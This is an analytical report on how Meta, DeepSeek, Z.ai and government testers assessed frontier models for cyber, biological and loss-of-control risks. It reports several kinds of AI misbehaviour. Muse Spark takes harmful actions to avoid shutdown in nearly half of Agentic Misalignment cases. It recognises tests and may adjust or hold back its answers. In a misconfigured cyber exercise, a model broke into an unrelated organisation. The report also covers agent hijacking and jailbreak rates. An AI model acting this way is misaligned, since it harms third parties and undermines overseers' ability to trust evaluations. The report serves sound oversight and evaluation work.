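Meta therefore gave better evidence for its "high risk" finding than for its claim to have reduced the risk. The safeguards may well have been good enough, especially with monitoring behind them. But the evidence doesn't include a sustained attempt by experts to break the finished product's biological and chemical safeguards, like UK AISI's attempt to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

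### Cyber tests

By contrast, Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate or lower" because Muse Spark wasn't very good at hacking. It succeeded in 65.4% of single attempts on Cybench, while Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, using 37 of the benchmark's 40 problems. Muse Spark solved almost all the easy problems but only 27.5% of the hard ones, and its success rate after 30 attempts at each problem was still 82.2%.

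Meta's elicitation was more careful here than in most of the cards described so far. It allowed up to 24 hours per attempt and up to 100 submitted answers, since human players also submit wrong answers. Meta found that a limit of one answer would have lowered the Cybench score by 5.6 percentage points. Reviewers checked every success for cheating and marked a few as failures because the model had found published solutions.

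Muse Spark scored 43.5% on CyberGym, a test using real software flaws, where Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier scored 66.6%. Labs give their models different tools in such tests, which can create a gap in scores, so Meta ran Claude Opus 4.6 in its own set-up and got 72.2%. In that comparison, Muse Spark fell behind because it mostly read the code and guessed at an input that would crash the program, while Claude compiled the program, added debugging messages and used the project's own testing tools.

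Irregular tested Muse Spark separately with its own methods. The model solved 19 of 27 tasks that each required a single hacking skill, but none of ten complete attacks in which it had to move through several connected machines, even with 20 tries at each. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did early reconnaissance well and sometimes broke in, but then couldn't put the steps together. The cyber rating is much easier to believe because an outside company reached the same conclusion as Meta.

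Meta also tested for fraud with 852 scenarios from Charlemagne Labs, in which the model tries to talk a simulated victim into an action such as clicking a link. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly higher than the four open-weight models it was compared with. Meta AI's safeguards cut the share of scam requests it complied with from 68.8% to less than 0.5%. Meta judged that the skill itself added little risk, partly because Charlemagne Labs found that persuading victims wasn't the main obstacle to large-scale scams.

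### Agents and loss of control

Muse Spark did worst when it could use tools. The table compares its weaker results, and one strong result, with those Meta obtained for three competitors. Lower numbers are better.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
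| AgentDojo, successful hijackings | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |
| Jailbreaks for cyber misuse that succeeded | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |

Meta treated most of the agent results as a baseline for future products. The model scored 26.0% on AgentHarm, but Meta AI couldn't yet use other companies' tools on a user's behalf, so an attacker had no obvious way to cause real harm with the behavior the benchmark measured. This was a fair reason not to hold back the April launch, but it would no longer apply once Meta sold the model for agent work.

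For loss of control, Meta asked whether Muse Spark could undermine its tests before release or its automated monitoring afterwards. A model could undermine the tests by speeding up AI research so much that new abilities appeared faster than anyone could assess them. Unlike Google DeepMind, Meta published reference points for its AI research tests. Muse Spark won a medal in 15.8% of attempts at 30 machine-learning competitions, compared with a reference point of 60%, and solved 42.9% of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with a reference point of about 50%. It beat the best published human result at least once on five of 20 research problems, the same number as each of the three competing models. Meta says that passing a reference point doesn't automatically change a model's rating.

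Muse Spark's competition score may be too low. The model had 24 hours for each task but submitted its work after less than four on average. Technical problems cut the number of runs from ten to four, and GPT-5.4 scored 18.6% in Meta's set-up, below the 23.33% OpenAI had reported. Muse Spark would still have needed almost four times its score to reach 60%, so better elicitation probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

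The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its assigned task noticeably worse. But on a stealth test from Google DeepMind, it scored 39.8, more than twice as high as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. In Agentic Misalignment, which gives a model the opportunity to do harm in pursuit of its goals or to avoid being shut down, Muse Spark took harmful actions in nearly half of cases. Meta called these tendencies acceptable because the model lacked the abilities to do much with them, an argument Meta would have to make again for every stronger model.

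### A model that recognises tests

Apollo Research tested a near-launch version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified the scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being tested.

Meta followed this up with its own checks. In 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, Muse Spark's output expressed a suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal tests. Meta then looked for signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour and found them in 3 of 20 evaluations. These were mainly external tests with public materials, which may have been in the model's training data. Meta went ahead with the launch, saying that none of the three evaluations measured dangerous capabilities or affected its decision.

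There is a good case for that decision. A model hiding its abilities would score badly on dangerous-capability tests, but Muse Spark scored well enough in biology to be rated "high risk", and it almost never mentioned being tested during those evaluations. In cybersecurity, where low scores did contribute to a more favorable rating, Irregular's private tasks gave similar results to Meta's. The product was a chatbot with few ways to act on bad intentions, and its filters and monitoring would work whether or not the model's good behavior was genuine. Awareness of being tested also didn't make the model behave well on every test, given how badly it did on Agentic Misalignment.

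Apollo's record may also be partly due to Muse Spark mentioning signs of testing that other models notice but don't mention. When Meta prompted models in a test of evaluation awareness, Muse Spark scored 42.9, about the same as GPT-5.4 and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.4.

But that possibility also weakens Meta's reasoning, because the follow-up depended heavily on the model's own answers. Meta admits that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole set of results look believable, and that behavioural tests can't rule this out. The same doubt applies to the low scores in AI research, since a model that stops four hours into a 24-hour task may have run out of ideas or may not have been trying.

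The three affected evaluations had no bearing on the launch, but that is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Meta chose which evaluations counted. Its loss-of-control assessment draws on tests of honesty and other tendencies, which a model's awareness of being tested is most likely to spoil. Three out of 20 is small but not negligible when nobody knows how to find the cases in which the model recognized a test without saying so.

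Meta was probably right not to delay a chatbot over this. A delay would have helped only if Meta had a better test to run in the meantime, and neither Meta nor Apollo seems to have had one. The decision is little evidence of whether it would be safe to give the same model control of a company's computers.

### What was public on launch day

On 8 April, Meta released the new framework and its main conclusions, but few of the details. It concluded that Muse Spark reliably refused requests about biological and chemical weapons and lacked the abilities needed for Meta's cyber and loss-of-control scenarios. It also disclosed Apollo's finding that day, though it could have waited. In a separate post, Meta promised "Safety & Preparedness Reports" with its evaluation results, the reasons for its decisions and the limitations it was still working on.

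The full report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Until then, readers had Meta's conclusions but not the details they needed to question them, such as the fact that the biology tests included no adaptive attacks. The delay was about half as long as xAI's with Grok 4, and there is much better evidence that Meta tested the model before launch. Meta quoted an outside evaluator's unflattering result at launch. Later in April, the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reported that Meta had used a test developed by the university's researchers and Scale AI before the release.

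### Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

Meta had promised further reports if it released versions with different risks, and it wrote one for Muse Spark Contemplating, which has several agents work on a problem together. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the same three areas and gives the same risk levels. xAI had left Grok 4.20's similar multi-agent option out of its dangerous-capability tests.

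Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, this time letting other companies build on the model through an API. Fortune reported that Zuckerberg promoted it as a cheap, capable model for agents. API access removed two of the limits that had made the April results tolerable. Customers could now connect the model to their own tools, so its weakness against hijacking became a practical problem. They could also connect it to specialised biology software, and Meta had postponed its assessment of new biological weapons until the model could be used this way.

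Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* is again more than 100 pages long. Meta rated the model "high risk" before safeguards and kept its rating for loss of control at "moderate or lower". It added tests of whether the model acknowledges its earlier misbehaviour, and interviews that asked the model about its training and deployment. The interviews are unusual, though a model that often suspects it is being tested may not answer candidly.

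The most serious evidence about Muse Spark 1.1 came from an accident during a cyber test, which Meta disclosed on 5 August. Irregular was running a capture-the-flag exercise, and the test environment was connected to the internet because of what Meta called a misconfiguration. The model found a security flaw in the systems of an organisation that had nothing to do with the exercise and used it to break in. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described these events in a letter to Zuckerberg and noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in similar breaches.

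In April, Muse Spark had failed at all ten of Irregular's complete attacks. The break-in shows that a model can do serious damage to a real organisation while scoring below the level its developer worries about. It doesn't prove that Muse Spark's successor would have passed Irregular's tests, since the victim may have been poorly defended and one flaw may have been enough. Developers also need to be able to keep a test contained, and this one wasn't, even though Meta had hired a specialist company for the work.

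The senator asked, among other things, who at Meta may approve a test with the model's cyber refusals reduced, whether Meta's staff had watched the tests as they happened, and whether the teams involved had followed the company's own procedures. She requested answers by 7 September. Meta's April report names the people who decide on a launch, but its governance section doesn't cover who approves a dangerous test.

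### Muse Wonder and the return to open weights

By early September Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company wouldn't say whether it would release the model's weights. In one week in October, Meta launched two more powerful models and published the weights of an older one.

Meta's launch post of 12 October, *Muse Wonder* (2026), presents the new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as agents that remember details about a user between conversations and keep working when they run into obstacles. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that the model card covers the same three areas as before, and the result has the same form. Meta couldn't rule out "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the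 remaining risk in all three areas as moderate or lower with them.

Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon", so customers at launch again had the conclusions before the details. The missing details matter more than they did in April because these models are meant to handle people's messages, calendars and private documents. On a test that counts the worst of several attempts, the first Muse Spark disclosed most of the personal details it had been given in at least one setting where sharing them was inappropriate. Meta says it trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission.

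Three days later, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which consists of the downloadable weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta kept Muse Wonder proprietary, and Wang gave security and performance as reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Holding back the strongest model is a sensible precaution, but since April Meta had been rating the weaker model's family "high risk" before safeguards.

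Most of the safeguards that lowered the April rating don't work on a downloaded copy. In April, Meta left malicious retraining out of its tests because it assumed users wouldn't have access to the weights. That assumption no longer holds, and PyTorch's announcement describes software people can use to train the model further.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledges that open weights need separate consideration. Meta gave the model extra safety training and reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also states that the model met the release thresholds in its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta put detailed results in a model card, but the announcement doesn't mention any test of what the model can do after someone has trained it to stop refusing, which is the most important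 test for an open-weight model with this history.

Meta also promised to publish a full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open soon. By the time the report appears, people will already have copies of the model that Meta can't recall.

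## DeepSeek and the tests that others run on its models

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. DeepSeek lists twelve releases from R1 to October 2026, counting updates. Its fullest account of safety testing covers R1 and is in a supplement to the R1 research paper, whereas Meta wrote more than 150 pages about the risks of one model, Muse Spark. Most of what the public knows about the dangers of later DeepSeek models comes from people who downloaded them and ran their own tests.

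### The safety report on R1

DeepSeek added the safety report to an expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Nature published in September 2025. Some of the comparison scores come from a public leaderboard as it stood in April, and DeepSeek's own tests include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February, so DeepSeek did at least that part of the work after R1 was publicly available to download.

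DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, including discrimination, privacy, terrorism, drugs and cybercrime. English translations brought the total to 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o classed each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time in a sample. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek combined the questions at random with 2,232 attack templates. It tested its models alone and then with the "risk control system" from its hosted service, which refuses requests that it flags as unsafe.

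| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek rates R1 without the risk control system as moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o. That rating is fair for direct questions, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek also writes that R1 handles questions about crime exceptionally well, but this is true only with the system switched on. Without it, R1 answered 28.9% of those questions unsafely, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

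DeepSeek could reach the American models only through their developers' services, which may have applied similar filters. Comparing them with R1 alone is therefore uneven, but it is still the relevant comparison for misuse, because people download R1 without filters.

DeepSeek acknowledges some of this. It warns that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that users can weaken the model's protections through further training. It advises developers who build services on its models to add their own risk controls, which a responsible business may do but someone seeking plans for explosives won't.

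These tests measure how often R1 answers a question it shouldn't. None of them is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and GPT-4o did not check whether the answers would work. In a 2025 evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for R1 under biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, AI research and scheming.

Academic tests support DeepSeek's less favorable numbers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave harmful answers to many unsafe prompts and seemed substantially less safe than V3. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small models from Google and Meta. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists earlier tests by Cisco's Robust Intelligence, Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs, all of which found serious weaknesses. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, an essay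 on R1's appearance in Nature, an AI governance researcher called for independent auditing and ethics review, which journal peer review doesn't replace.

### V4 and the models after it

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek estimates that its reasoning is three to six months behind the best proprietary models. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is nearly 60 pages long and covers the model's design, training and performance. It has no section on safety, and its results include no dangerous-capability evaluations, jailbreak tests or external evaluations.

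DeepSeek clearly knows how to evaluate a model. It compared V4's answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro's on 3,170 everyday writing requests in Chinese. Human judges compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks without knowing which model wrote which answer. More than 50 engineers contributed about 200 programming problems from their own work, and DeepSeek kept the best 30 as a test. The company also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4 was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes.

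DeepSeek also has much of the equipment that dangerous-capability testing needs. To train and test agents, it built a platform that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated computer environments at once, including full virtual machines. Cyber testers need environments like these so that a model can attack a simulated network. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in different subjects and combined their skills in V4. It could use the same methods for elicitation, for example by training a version of V4 on hacking tasks to see how capable it becomes. Biology would be harder, because DeepSeek would need outside experts or existing question sets. But xAI ran public biology tests with a safety team of two or three people, so a shortage of specialists doesn't explain why DeepSeek has published no such results.

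The V4 report gives little indication of who does safety work at DeepSeek. It lists more than 200 people under "Research & Engineering" and 48 under "Business & Compliance", with no separate safety team. Some people in either group may work on safety, and the compliance staff probably deal with Chinese content rules. DeepSeek also thanks a group of testers, but for feedback on the model's capabilities rather than its safety.

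In the only report of unpublished tests, a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post in 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", particularly self-replication and offensive cyber skills. The company didn't disclose the results, the dates or which models it had tested, according to the account on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The report is plausible because DeepSeek had the tools for both tests. But it rests on one anonymous source, doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, and came out before V4.

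DeepSeek has since published a result from a cybersecurity test, but it presented the result as evidence of performance. When it released V4.1-Flash in September 2026, it announced that the model had beaten Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on several benchmarks, including CyberGym, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Meta used CyberGym to help decide whether Muse Spark was too dangerous to release. DeepSeek has therefore measured at least one dangerous capability, but it has published no safety framework that defines what score would be cause for concern. When it announced its next update in October, it promoted better benchmark results, faster work and shorter answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

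In November DeepSeek began offering other developers a set of services, including one for "model safety". This service may be a version of the risk controls that DeepSeek recommended in the R1 paper. If so, it could make apps built on DeepSeek's models safer, but it wouldn't affect people who run the weights without it.

### What Chinese rules make a developer test

Chinese law requires DeepSeek to test its public chatbot. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures require them to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent illegal content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights.

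The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, turns these duties into tests. It is formally voluntary, but it gives providers a template for the assessment they need in order to register. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Providers need at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Separate tests check that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

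This takes a lot of work, because a provider has to write the questions, keep them up to date, judge the answers and maintain lists of forbidden keywords. It could employ dozens of people to do this and still have nobody testing for dangerous capabilities.

A model can pass the official test by refusing every question about weapons, so a pass is weak evidence of how an open-weight model behaves once users have removed the refusals. The legal duty applies to the public service, where DeepSeek can use its risk control system, but not to the weights on their own.

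DeepSeek presumably ran such tests for its chatbot, but it hasn't published the results. The four main categories in its R1 safety report are discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, which omit the political content listed first in the official standard. Independent Chinese research may share the law's narrow focus. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* used a benchmark based on the official list of risks, so it examined the content of answers rather than dangerous capabilities.

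Chinese authorities do recognise more extreme dangers. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warns that AI might become self-aware, escape human control and seek outside resources to copy itself, according to Digitimes. It also covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance and doesn't oblige DeepSeek to test for these risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that since R1's release China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks, while investing heavily in AI and encouraging its use.

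Some researchers in China know how to run the missing tests. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses models in seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception. The laboratory based its tests on a framework it had written with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework is voluntary, but DeepSeek could use the methods without depending on an American or British evaluator.

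DeepSeek has made fewer international promises than Meta or xAI. It joined other Chinese firms in making voluntary safety commitments in China, but Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the 2024 summit, according to an earlier Carnegie Endowment analysis. Critics therefore can't accuse DeepSeek of breaking the Seoul commitments, as they could accuse xAI over Grok 4.

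In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers of frontier models to get government approval before sharing them abroad. In theory, this would let officials ask for test results while they could still stop a release. However, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that the proposal would automatically approve open-source technology, and reports a view that its real purpose may be to stop Western companies from buying Chinese start-ups. As it stands, the proposal probably wouldn't make DeepSeek test for anything new.

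### The American government's tests

CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

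DeepSeek's models did much worse on safeguards than on capabilities. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions from an attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

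CAISI next evaluated the larger version of V4, V4 Pro, and published its findings on 1 May 2026, a week after the preview came out. It used nine benchmarks in five subjects and called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) includes these scores:

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
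| Translating software into another programming language | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Expert-level science problems | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |

CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI found the values that best fitted the results, giving the five subjects equal weight. It then converted ability into a score scaled so that each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as high.

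On this scale, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. If V4 Pro is as capable in those subjects, DeepSeek has published the weights of a model that OpenAI would have released only with protections.

CAISI's overall score can't settle this because it is an average. V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5 at hacking but close to it on the science questions, so its lag in biology may be shorter than eight months. But general science questions are a poor substitute for tests of virology or laboratory work, and CAISI reported no such tests for V4 Pro. It also reported no jailbreak or hijacking results, so its 2026 evaluation provides less information about safeguards than its 2025 one.

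The hacking score may also be too low. CAISI estimated it from a subset of the 285 challenges and ran the model in a standard agent program, with a limit of one million tokens per task by CAISI's weighted count. In UK AISI's network test, which used different tasks, GPT-5.5 was still improving at 100 million tokens. An attacker with a downloaded copy of V4 Pro can use as many tokens as they can pay for.

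The research organisation FAR.AI independently evaluated V4 Pro's safeguards and reported in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak already public for the previous model, V3.2, still worked on V4 Pro without changes. DeepSeek could have found this jailbreak before the release by searching social media, so it seems that either nobody checked or nobody with the authority to delay the release thought it important enough.

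As of early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news included no later evaluation of DeepSeek, though it included assessments of newer Z.ai models. CAISI had therefore published no results for V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek says beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests.

### A rival government and the wrong version

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, and its instructions from the White House refer to "adversary" AI systems. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Supporters of banning DeepSeek from government devices quickly took up the report, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which may interest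 American officials but has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

This interest is a good reason to distrust the way officials present the results, but a weaker reason to reject the numbers. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests, R1 had already given unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. Outsiders can't repeat CAISI's private benchmarks, but anyone with the hardware can try jailbreaks on the same weights. For V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on the graduate-level science questions.

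CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek also has an interest in which tests are used. On the benchmarks it selected for its V4 report, the model looked about two months behind the leading American ones.

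Another objection is that results from downloaded weights don't apply to DeepSeek's app. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware, without the risk controls of DeepSeek's service. Those controls made a very large difference in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1. The 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528 is much closer to DeepSeek's result for R1 without the controls than with them. Quoting it as the risk to an ordinary user of the chatbot would be misleading.

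For deliberate misuse, though, the weights are the right thing to test, because an attacker will use whichever is more useful, the filtered service or the unfiltered copy. The objection is stronger against the comparison with American models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 run on their developers' servers, where filters can block requests, while gpt-oss is open-weight like R1. NIST's announcement gives one combined figure for the American models' resistance to jailbreaks, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from better training and how much from hosting.

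### Testing after the weights are public

DeepSeek can change the safeguards on its app and servers for everyone at once, as OpenAI did after UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5. But if a tester finds a dangerous ability in weights that people have already downloaded, DeepSeek can only publish a safer version and ask them to switch. People who want the dangerous ability are the most likely to keep the old version. CAISI's 2025 evaluation reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January of that year.

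DeepSeek published V4's weights in April with what it called a "preview", and didn't announce the general release of V4 Pro until August. With a hosted product, a developer could use the months in between to respond to outside tests, but DeepSeek could no longer change the weights it had published. CAISI finished its evaluation within about a week, which is very fast for this kind of work but was still too late to affect the release of those weights.

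Other people can also change the model in ways that DeepSeek never tested. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how another laboratory retrained all the parameters of V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware, three months after the preview. That project was not malicious, and it took a lot of computing, but removing refusals usually takes far less. A safety test of the original weights therefore can't establish how an altered copy will behave unless the tester has tried the same changes.

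Late tests can still show companies that they shouldn't connect V4 to their email without extra protection, help governments prepare for attacks, and give DeepSeek a reason to do better next time. Few people own enough hardware to run V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, so most will use it through a hosting company that can add filters or remove the model. These controls won't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, and the smaller V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, is easier to run.

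Governments can restrict the developer more easily than the model. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert note that it is unclear how the order will apply to models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's models or trained on their output.

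## Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI

Three other Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also publish the weights of powerful models, but they have been more open about safety than DeepSeek. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey and later held back a model's weights because the model was so good at hacking. Moonshot AI says it removed hacking material from the training of its newest model. Alibaba didn't answer the survey, but the Future of Life Institute found it more transparent than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

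### Z.ai's safety team and its Seoul promise

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. It had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A company of that size can easily afford agent tests, but a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would cost nearly 2% of its annual revenue, which is a lot to ask of one developer.

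The "10+" technical staff whom Z.ai reported in the survey work on product safety in its Safety Center. That team is several times the size xAI's was for most of 2025, but xAI's two or three people worked on preventing major harms, and Z.ai may have nobody who does that full time. Z.ai reported no external testing before release.

The Institute credits Z.ai for some of its measures to handle incidents and to limit the risks of using its own models internally. But it says that leaving the most extreme dangers entirely to government guidance, as Z.ai does, amounts to "complete passivity".

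Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The Institute, which collected evidence until early June 2026, found that Z.ai still had none. xAI was six months late but did produce one. A shortage of staff is a poor excuse, because ten people could write a framework in a few weeks, especially with so many published examples to copy from.

In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed separate, voluntary domestic commitments that call for safety teams and red-teaming. These commitments are easier to keep than the Seoul promise and harder for outsiders to check, because a company can red-team a model without publishing anything.

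### CyberGym as advertising and as risk assessment

Z.ai's February technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), presents GLM-5 as a model for programming and agent tasks. Z.ai reported a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, the test built on real software flaws, and treated it as another measure of the model's capability. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June. Two months later, it gave GLM-5.2's CyberGym score as 77.2% in the model card for *GLM-5.3*, where the comparison helped to promote the new model, which scored 84.5%.

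Z.ai's test method would suit a risk assessment quite well. GLM-5.3 had one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, with no time limit. Z.ai removed the code's version history and blocked most websites so that the model couldn't look up the answers. But the card gives no threshold, doesn't discuss who might misuse the skill, and draws no conclusion about whether the model is safe to release. A high score on this test is good publicity for Z.ai, though Meta would have counted one against releasing Muse Spark.

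In one respect the advertisement is the more trustworthy of the two. A company that wants to show off has every reason to draw out the most its model can do, while a company that wants to show its model is harmless may be tempted to stop early. The weakness of advertising is in the choice of tests. Z.ai's card includes these two, both of which concern hacking:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours |
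|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 130 of 869 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 80.0% | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 78.5% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 293 |

On CyberGym the six models are within eight points of each other, and GLM-5.3 comes first. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3 and eleven times as many as Qwen3.8-Max. KIberblick's German-language *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the model as first-rate at finding flaws but worse than the best closed models at writing the finished attack. Z.ai deserves credit for publishing both results, because a reader who saw only the CyberGym score would think that the gap with the American models had closed.

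### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed the release of its weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

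It isn't clear how much the result surprised Z.ai. The company writes in its card that the skill developed "faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and that the ability appeared as the model practised in longer and more varied programming environments. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts could be true if those tasks were a small part of the training. Still, a developer that trains a model on hacking should expect this skill to improve and should measure it during training.

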